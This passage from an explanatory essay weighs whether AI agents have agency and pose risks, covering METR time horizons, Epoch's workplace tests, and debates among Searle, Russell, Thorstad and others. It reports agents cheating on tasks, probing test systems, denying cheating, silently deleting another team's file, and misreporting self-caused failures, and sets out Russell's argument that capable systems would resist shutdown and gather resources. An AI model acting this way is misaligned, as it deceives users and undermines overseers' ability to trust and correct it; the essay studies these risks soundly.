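| Is easiest to predict by assuming beliefs and wants | Hardly | To some extent | To some extent | Yes |
| Would act differently if its actions had other effects | Not by itself | The species would; individuals perhaps | In finding its way, but not in cleaning a spot | Yes, within a task |

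The verdicts differ because the standards concern different things. Barandiaran and Burge ask what sort of thing is acting and whether success matters to it, while Dennett and Kenton ask how its behaviour depends on what the behaviour achieves. The coding agent has nothing at stake, but it can respond in many more ways than the amoeba, which has a great deal at stake. A machine therefore doesn't have to match the amoeba before it can do anything more advanced.

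### How long a task can an AI agent finish?

Passing Kenton's test on a small repair shows very little agency. Longer jobs are harder because the agent has to keep to its goal over many steps and recover from its own mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to METR's summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents at the time often had the skills for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in a row.

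The result is a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI agent gets. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where there are no reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
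2. The AI agent attempts each task six times. The tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, P is 50%. If b were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

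A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of capable newcomers, because the professionals who were timed had never worked on the project before.

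Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have gone much further:

| Model | When reported | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
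| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information about METR's newest results.

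Growth has also sped up. On the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023 onwards, compared with 196 days over the whole record. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Faisal puts the doubling time in November 2026 at roughly 3.6 months, also about tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

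### How far the measurements can be trusted

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 could be wrong by a wide margin, mainly because METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set would take a person eight hours or more. By March, according to Cotra, models could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. If an agent rarely fails, its results provide little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would drop to one half. In May METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

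METR's update of November 2026 included much longer tasks, but the lengths of very long tasks are more often estimates, because it is expensive to pay several professionals to spend weeks on the same job. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update, acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is becoming more difficult.

Statisticians have also questioned what the steps on METR's chart mean. The method assumes that each time the human time for a task is multiplied by a given amount, the task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the results for 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily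 with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been easier than the chart suggests, but the similar difficulty of these shorter tasks cannot explain the horizon's growth from hours to days.

A second reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), adjusted the human times for differences in people's speed and for their occasional failures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

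The evidence supports the direction of the trend well, but not the exact horizon of any one model. An agent that had a goal only in the sense that a thermostat does would be unlikely to finish a job that takes an expert several days and in which each repair can reveal a new fault.

### Work that is harder to score

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but most jobs don't. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. He used a stricter horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its real work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

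The gap is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Naam had to infer the METR-style figure from scores on a different index, and critics replied that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible for anyone. But even a much smaller gap would mean that agents are far less dependable in messy settings than on tidy tests.

METR found a similar weakness when it tested judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and difficult when quality is a matter of opinion or takes months to show.

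Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which the research group Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked each result against the requirements an employee would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. It still counted this as failure, because someone would have had to correct or reject every piece of work. Epoch had left out making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

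One of the mistakes bears directly on agency. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, without recognising that its own action had caused them. A system that often made this mistake would have trouble with Kenton's test, since it cannot correct a policy if it attributes the results to something else.

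Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. Two of Anthropic's Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points in less than a month.

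These results show that current agents are unreliable employees, but not that they lack agency. Epoch's standard is far above basic agency, and no amoeba or lizard could meet it. The results do show a limit to the agents' self-correction, which works well when a test fails and an error message appears, but much less well when nothing in the surroundings indicates a mistake.

### Robots and simulated animals

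Both Noë and Brooks compared machines with animals, so robots may seem a fairer test than programs that write code. Robots were improving slowly until recently. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the programs that turn a robot's camera images and sensor readings into movements. By its measure, the ability of the best program grew by a factor of 2.4 in the year to August 2026, then by a factor of more than nine in the next three months. Over those three months, the share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025.

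General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every program designed specifically to control robots. This counts against LeCun's argument that models trained on text lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has, although a cat still moves far better than these robots. Robots remain slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground calculates that at the recent pace the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test within a year, but this projection is based on three months of unusually fast growth.

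None of this progress brings robots biologically closer to an amoeba, because better control of an arm doesn't give a robot a metabolism. Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University came nearer in 2025 with robots made of magnetic bars. These robots can grow larger or move better by attaching loose bars to their bodies. But the bars come from a workshop, and the robots don't have to keep collecting them to survive.

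Another approach is to copy an animal's nervous system into a computer. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The map was not enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour, since it shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect one another. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) have since simulated more than 125,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and correctly predicted which ones would trigger feeding movements.

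A simulated fly of this kind responds to sugar but never needs it. Its programmers could add a need by giving it a simulated body that breaks down without food. Whether it would then have biological agency is disputed. Someone might argue that a simulated cell no more keeps itself alive than a simulated storm gets anything wet. But Barandiaran and colleagues define agency by how a system is organised and do not limit it to living organisms, so they would need a further reason to exclude a simulated cell with the right organisation.

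### Are the goals only borrowed?

People who deny that machines are agents can accept every test result so far. A coding agent tries to make a test pass because a user asked it to, and does it well because a company trained it. They can say that the goals belong to the user and the company, and that the agent is a complicated means of reaching them. As with Watson, Noë would say that people did the work by using the machine.

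The agent sets itself smaller goals that nobody mentioned, such as finding a missing component. This does not answer the objection, because the agent pursues them only to reach the goal it was given.

Dennett imagined someone who wants to survive into the twenty-fifth century in a frozen capsule and builds a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for centuries, with nobody awake to instruct it. Its goals are borrowed from the sleeper, but biologists can describe human beings in much the same way, as machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. Dennett argued that if borrowed goals prevent the robot from being an agent, they ought to prevent us from being agents too.

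Defenders of biological agency can reply that having a stake in the outcome matters more than where a goal came from. Evolution gave the amoeba its taste for bacteria, but the amoeba dies if it goes hungry, while the coding agent loses nothing if the test fails. This objection is stronger than the one about borrowing because it identifies a difference that exists now, whatever the two systems' histories. It also narrows the disagreement. Both sides can agree that the coding agent adapts its actions to a goal. They differ over whether something without a stake in the result acts for itself, which is a separate question from whether it could be dangerous.

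Barandiaran and colleagues would have to change their verdict for a machine that obtained its own energy, made and repaired its own parts, and adjusted its behaviour to avoid breaking down. A protocell built in a laboratory might be the first artificial thing to qualify. Software is a harder case. Suppose an AI agent earned money online and used it to rent the computers it runs on. It would keep itself running by its own activity and stop if it ran out of money. But its files would remain, and someone could restart it years later, which is not possible with a dead amoeba. Burge's account gives even less guidance, because it concerns organisms and does not settle what would make a machine count as one.

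Noë's 2024 position seems to rule out such an observation, and an agent's performance on tasks doesn't affect whether it meets the condition he set in 2014. An AI agent with a time horizon of a year would have no more at stake than one with a time horizon of a minute.

The functional view is easier to test, because researchers can change what an agent's commands do and see whether it finds another way to reach its goal. If agents succeeded only when everything worked as it had in training, that would be good evidence that they were repeating memorised sequences. Agents that read an unexpected error message and change their approach are evidence against this, though Astra's faulty experiment shows that they don't always notice their own errors.

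## Is a machine dangerous only if it has purposes of its own?

A machine can do great harm without motives of its own, though it would need them to hate people. This bears on the first premise of the argument for waiting, that a singularity worth fearing requires machines that act for themselves. Noë took that premise for granted, and his Berkeley colleague John Searle had defended something close to it a month earlier.

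### Searle on real and apparent motives

Searle's essay "What Your Computer Can't Know" ran in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. It reviewed a book by Floridi along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns of machines far more capable than people.

Searle separates facts that hold whatever anybody thinks, such as a mountain's height, from facts that depend on people's attitudes, such as a banknote's status as money. In his view, a person's consciousness is the first kind of fact and a computer's computation is the second. The educational site COVE summarises his point by saying that when a computer adds 2 and 2, the output means nothing until a person interprets it.

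Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the rest of the argument in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). If we fear that a machine will destroy us out of malice, Searle writes, the malice has to be real, and without consciousness it can't be. Computers are not conscious, so they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He concludes that there is no real danger of their rising up "all by themselves". He also denies that Deep Blue literally played chess against Kasparov, much as Noë denies that Watson competed on *Jeopardy!*

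Dennett would reject Searle's claim that motives require consciousness, but even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't show that machines without motives are safe. He finds it easy to imagine robots that a person has programmed to kill every human they recognise. These robots would kill without having motives. At most, his argument shows that somebody conscious must be behind any deliberate attack, and it doesn't rule out harm that nobody intends.

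Bensinger gives an example of such harm. In 2012, faulty code in the trading programs of Knight Capital, a financial firm, made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The programs had no malice, and the programmers did not want the losses.

Bensinger thinks Searle and Brooks were both responding to a film plot in which machines become more and more human until they resent their masters. In Bostrom's scenario, machines become better at planning and science, and treat people as resources or competition in their plans. Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and he makes no assumption about whether such a machine would have thoughts in Searle's full sense. Bensinger asks readers to imagine themselves on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue moves a knight that can crush them. They would care much more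 about which moves it was likely to make than about whether it was really playing chess.

He does allow that Searle's argument could still be right in one way. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that a machine would need it to plan as well as people do. But in that case a lack of consciousness would limit what machines can do, and their performance would be evidence of whether that limit exists.

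### Good decisions, bad objectives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the best-known reply to the critics in November 2014. In *Of myths and moonshine*, he located the danger in "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". The quality of a decision here means its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

For each outcome *o* that might follow from an action *a*, the system multiplies the outcome's probability by its value, U(o), and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. People supply U, and they may leave out something they care about. In a passage reproduced by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, Russell writes that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

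Suppose a farmer asks a program to grow as much wheat as possible. The program controls how much water the farm pumps from a river that carries 100 million litres a day. If the farm takes *w* million litres a day, it harvests 20√*w* tonnes. At present it takes 25 million litres, harvests 100 tonnes and leaves three-quarters of the river for the town downstream. Since every extra litre adds some wheat, the program raises *w* to 100. The harvest doubles to 200 tonnes and the river runs dry. The last million litres adds only about one tonne, but the program pumps it anyway because its objective counts only wheat.

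The farmer could put a value on the river. If each million litres left in it counts for as much as two tonnes of wheat, the program maximises 20√*w* + 2(100 − *w*), which peaks at *w* = 25. A ban on taking more than 25 million litres is less effective, because if the farm also has a well, the program will stay within the limit and pump out the groundwater instead.

A less capable program that tried only amounts close to those the farm had used before might have stopped at 30 and done less damage. The farmer might then never have learned that the objective was faulty. A mistake in the objective can therefore become more dangerous as the system gets better at its job.

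Russell's word "often" is needed because an unmentioned variable goes to an extreme only if changing it keeps improving the result that the objective mentions. If too much water drowned the wheat, so that the harvest peaked at *w* = 40, the program would stop there and leave most of the water in the river.

### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it succeed at its task. Bostrom makes the same argument about a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

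Suppose such a program has a 90% chance of reaching its target if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can stop them from switching it off without hindering its task, the chance rises to 90%. The calculation would be the same whether the program made paperclips or looked for a cure for malaria. More computers might raise the 90% further, whatever the task. Russell therefore calls Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must protect their own existence "strictly unnecessary" in the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*.

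The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that stories about AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. LeCun makes a similar point about the wish to dominate. Bensinger agrees that intelligence doesn't determine a system's final goals. But he argues that systems with very different final goals may still need the same means, so a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

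But a goal alone isn't enough to produce this behaviour. The system has to choose actions by predicting their effects, and its options have to include gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Deep Blue would have played better on a bigger computer, but it could only choose chess moves. The task also has to be long or open-ended enough for the effort to be worthwhile. A program with one minute to answer one question would gain little from a second data centre. And nothing else in the objective can outweigh the benefit. If the pi program's penalty for obstructing its operators were larger than its gain from the extra 18 percentage points, it would have no reason to obstruct them.

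Bensinger says Bostrom's case also assumes that engineers can build something like Deep Blue that works on the world in general, and that the gap between what they meant and what they wrote won't simply stop it from working. Many faulty programs just crash. The argument is also about most of the goals that somebody could write down, and developers may avoid the dangerous ones when they choose goals for their systems. It is a good reason to check what a capable system does about its own shutdown, but it doesn't show how likely the system is to resist.

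### Are misuse and bad engineering the real problems?

Russell agrees with his critics that machines get their goals from people. Machines "have no objectives of their own", he wrote in the New York Times in 2019, in a passage that The Lowdown Blog reprints.

Noë finds the same fact reassuring. In *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017), an essay for National Public Radio, he returns to his contrast between computers and living things. He argues that AI's big problem is autonomy, not intelligence, because computers are tools and "their intentions are our intentions". He takes up Dennett's view that the real risk is that people will depend too much on machines. If the power grid failed, people would be back in the nineteenth century without the skills people had then. Elsewhere, Noë warns of a "serious and immediate pressing danger" that somebody might write a program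 to turn off the systems people rely on.

The critics can make a strong reply to Russell. If a machine's goals come from people, a harmful machine is either a weapon someone is using or a badly made tool. Societies already have laws against misusing weapons, and engineers already test and repair bad tools, neither of which requires a theory of superintelligence.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier makes a similar argument in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the talk that Russell was answering. He compares terrorists who send out cheap killer drones with an AI system that does the same. He argues that it makes little difference who or what sends the drones, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that turns a decision into a physical effect. Society should therefore concentrate on controlling drones. But if the drones are equally deadly in both cases, his comparison also undermines the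 premise that a machine is dangerous only if it has purposes of its own. Actuators are also harder to control when an AI system is connected to the internet because, as Russell noted, it can then reach billions of screens and most of our infrastructure.

J. Mark Bishop, a researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, combines disbelief in the singularity with fear of AI. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he argues that computers lack three things:

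- Consciousness. Over a limited period, one can match the successive states of any physical object to the steps of a program. If running the program produced consciousness, a cup of tea would be conscious too.
- Understanding. Searle imagined himself following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. He could produce perfect answers without understanding a word.
- Mathematical insight. Here Bishop relies on Penrose's argument that mathematicians can see truths that no fixed set of formal rules can prove.

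Bishop concludes that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone, so machines will never make people redundant. A robot that can't form its own goals would also have no reason to try to subjugate humanity unless an engineer programmed it to. If a lack of insight was supposed to keep machines from producing new mathematics, results such as OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication count heavily against that claim. They don't settle whether computers are conscious or understand anything.

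Yet Bishop thinks AI may threaten human existence, because armed machines could act on poor judgement faster than people can step in. He calls this "Artificial Stupidity". In his light-hearted example, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, up to $23,698,655.93 in 2011. If one program matches its rival's price and the other charges 25% more, a $30 book reaches about $20 million after only 60 rounds. His serious example is the border between North and South Korea, where the South installed robots with machine guns in 2010. People operated those robots remotely, but he fears that two largely automatic forces could turn a minor incursion into a nuclear confrontation.

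Ordinary engineering could fix the pricing programs by capping their prices. Russell wants engineering too, and compares work on AI's objectives to containment in fusion research, which fusion scientists treat as part of their job. The disagreement is about whether the usual methods are enough. Engineers rely on finding a fault in tests, correcting it and trying again. That works less well if tests miss the fault, or if a correction merely moves it, as the ban on river water did. It doesn't work at all if nobody recovers from the first serious failure.

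### AI agents that cheat

Tests of AI agents give some evidence about the first two problems. They measure reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for. Researchers can count cases of this "cheating" without deciding whether the agent has an inner life.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, traces reward hacking to loopholes in training tasks, which a model may learn to use because doing so earns a high reward. Nobody chose these loopholes, which complicates Noë's claim that a machine's intentions are ours. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* argues that an agent's stated objective is only a proxy for the policy actually running, which training selected because it scored well with the graders people chose.

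In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test, and the table combines both sets of results.

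| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The case closely resembles the farm. The user asked for free space without mentioning other people's files, and deleting a large file was a quick way to get it.

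The low rates at the top of the table support the critics' view, because they suggest that developers can greatly reduce the problem. Instructions can also help, but less reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Detailed warnings against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, much as the farm program switched from the river to the well.

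A company that tested AI agents one at a time could badly underestimate what a team of them would do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone mostly cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. The share that cheated was 94% when the cheat they saw was labelled as accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

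None of these experiments shows that an agent wants anything for itself. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that some agents write out plans to fool the grader. But Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models and found that 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale, and that the models often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. That is as consistent with misreading the task as with deceit. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a more worrying pattern. All five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

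The exact rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, the same as Fable, but Gray Swan's range of uncertainty for that score runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The company pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human inspectors or AI judges to detect cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent uses one.

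Cheating on an office task is also very different from gathering resources or resisting shutdown. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that a model that cheats this way will cause more serious trouble when the stakes are higher. Gray Swan's rates don't test that prediction, but Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August that gives it some support, since models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

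Most harms reported from ordinary use are small. Reward Hacking in the Wild, the project behind the essay on graders, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 41% as causing no real damage and 3.4% as causing severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because people seldom post when an agent behaves well.

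### What each danger requires

| Feared outcome | What the machine needs |
|---|---|
| It attacks people out of hatred or ambition | Motives of its own and, if Searle is right, consciousness |
| People misuse it or become helpless without it | No agency |
| Automatic systems provoke one another until the situation is out of control | Fixed responses, like a thermostat's |
| It pursues a faulty objective and ruins something the objective left out | Skill at optimising, and functional agency if it has to adapt as it goes |
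| It gathers resources and resists shutdown | Functional agency, long-range planning and the means to carry out its plans |

Only the first outcome requires a machine with purposes of its own. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require one either, since his argument assumes only that machines are better than people at designing machines.

The argument for waiting therefore depends on an ambiguity in "act for themselves", since neither meaning of the phrase makes both premises true. If it means biological agency, the AI systems now in use don't have it, but they could be dangerous without it. If it means functional agency, the most serious accidents may well require it, but coding agents already have some.

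Noë's amoeba still illustrates a real danger. The pi program would resist shutdown only to continue its task, so its designers could remove that reason by changing the objective. A machine that had to keep itself in existence, as an amoeba does, would have a reason to resist shutdown no matter what task people gave it.

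## Would capable AI agents set off an intelligence explosion?

AI agents could become very capable without setting off an intelligence explosion. An explosion also requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, even though the easiest improvements usually come first. In the year to October 2026, progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Nobody has yet shown that AI-driven progress can keep accelerating by itself.

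Good's argument requires only that machines surpass people at designing machines, so biological agency has little to do with the answer. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They were concerned about the work AI might do in a laboratory, which depends on its skill.

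### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument with three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Each premise assumes that nothing interferes, and a lack of motivation would count as interference. But even if a machine has no wishes of its own, its owners can supply the motivation to build a successor by giving it the task, so the premises need not assume agency.

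Besides the argument from simulating the brain, Chalmers supports the first premise with an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too.

For the second premise, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to get a child far more intelligent than anyone alive. Training a language model is closer to an extendible method. Companies have improved their models for years by adding computing power and better algorithms, and models built this way have now produced proofs that mathematicians had failed to find.

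The third premise, which rests on Good's reasoning, is the most contentious. Chalmers points out that the reasoning needs a further assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis: gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence levels off about 21% above the human level.

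Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow than to shrink. He argues that among people, a fairly small difference in ability can make an enormous difference to what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing worked in a new field, before anyone had made its easiest discoveries, so his success is little evidence of what the same talent would achieve after forty generations of designers had worked on the same problems.

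The proportionality thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month, or half a century at one a year. The words "soon after" in the third premise therefore need separate evidence about how quickly research proceeds as it gets harder.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect the growth that an intelligence explosion would then require.

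An intelligence explosion would require growth that is both fast and long-lasting. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow for what most people mean by an explosion. Writers therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has increased a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims like this start out so implausible that only very strong evidence could make them credible.

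He gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth in population and projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The model fitted past data well, but birth rates later fell, and the population this year is about eight billion.

Research also tends to get harder as it goes on. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became eighteen times less productive, and chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more money and labour. Thorstad compares the search for ideas to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first.

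Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept all of this. Progress in medicine never added researchers to the field, because drugs can't do research, but progress in AI might. An explosion would depend on AI adding research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, and we can't tell from the history of drug research whether it will.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. A process with several essential parts can't go much faster than its slowest part allows. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on a new model instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would go only ten times faster. Defenders can reply that tenfold would still be a dramatic change, and that AI may take over the last tenth too. The second reply doesn't work for steps that are slow for reasons other than intelligence, such as building a power station or waiting for a training run to finish.

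Physical limits will eventually stop the process. Engineers can't make a transistor smaller than an atom, and every computation uses energy. Chalmers accepts this but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit.

Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies hardware capacity by about 33 million. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and Thorstad reasonably asks what "intelligent" would have to mean for that to be true. In chess, for instance, programmers have needed many times more computing power for each equal gain in playing strength. But researchers can study the feedback loop without a scale of general intelligence. They only need to know how much more AI research gets done when AI improves, which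 they can try to measure.

### When does each improvement speed up the next?

Economists describe the loop with an equation that Charles Jones first used in 1995 for research in general. Let A be the level of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. For a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that amount fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let E be research effort. Then

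growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because a second team will repeat some of the first team's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With illustrative values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the same effort improves software at only 76% of the old rate once the software is twice as good, because 2^(−0.4) is about 0.76. Restoring the old rate takes 59% more effort. As long as people do the research, developers can add that effort only by hiring more researchers or giving them more equipment, and they have to do it again after every doubling.

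Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. That is more than the 59% increase needed to keep the pace, so progress speeds up. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 instead, developers would need 2.8 times the effort to keep the pace. Effort would only double, so progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research.

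In both cases E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A increases, its growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is less than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The last column of the table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for software to become about 1,000 times better |
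|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 1 | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 10 years |

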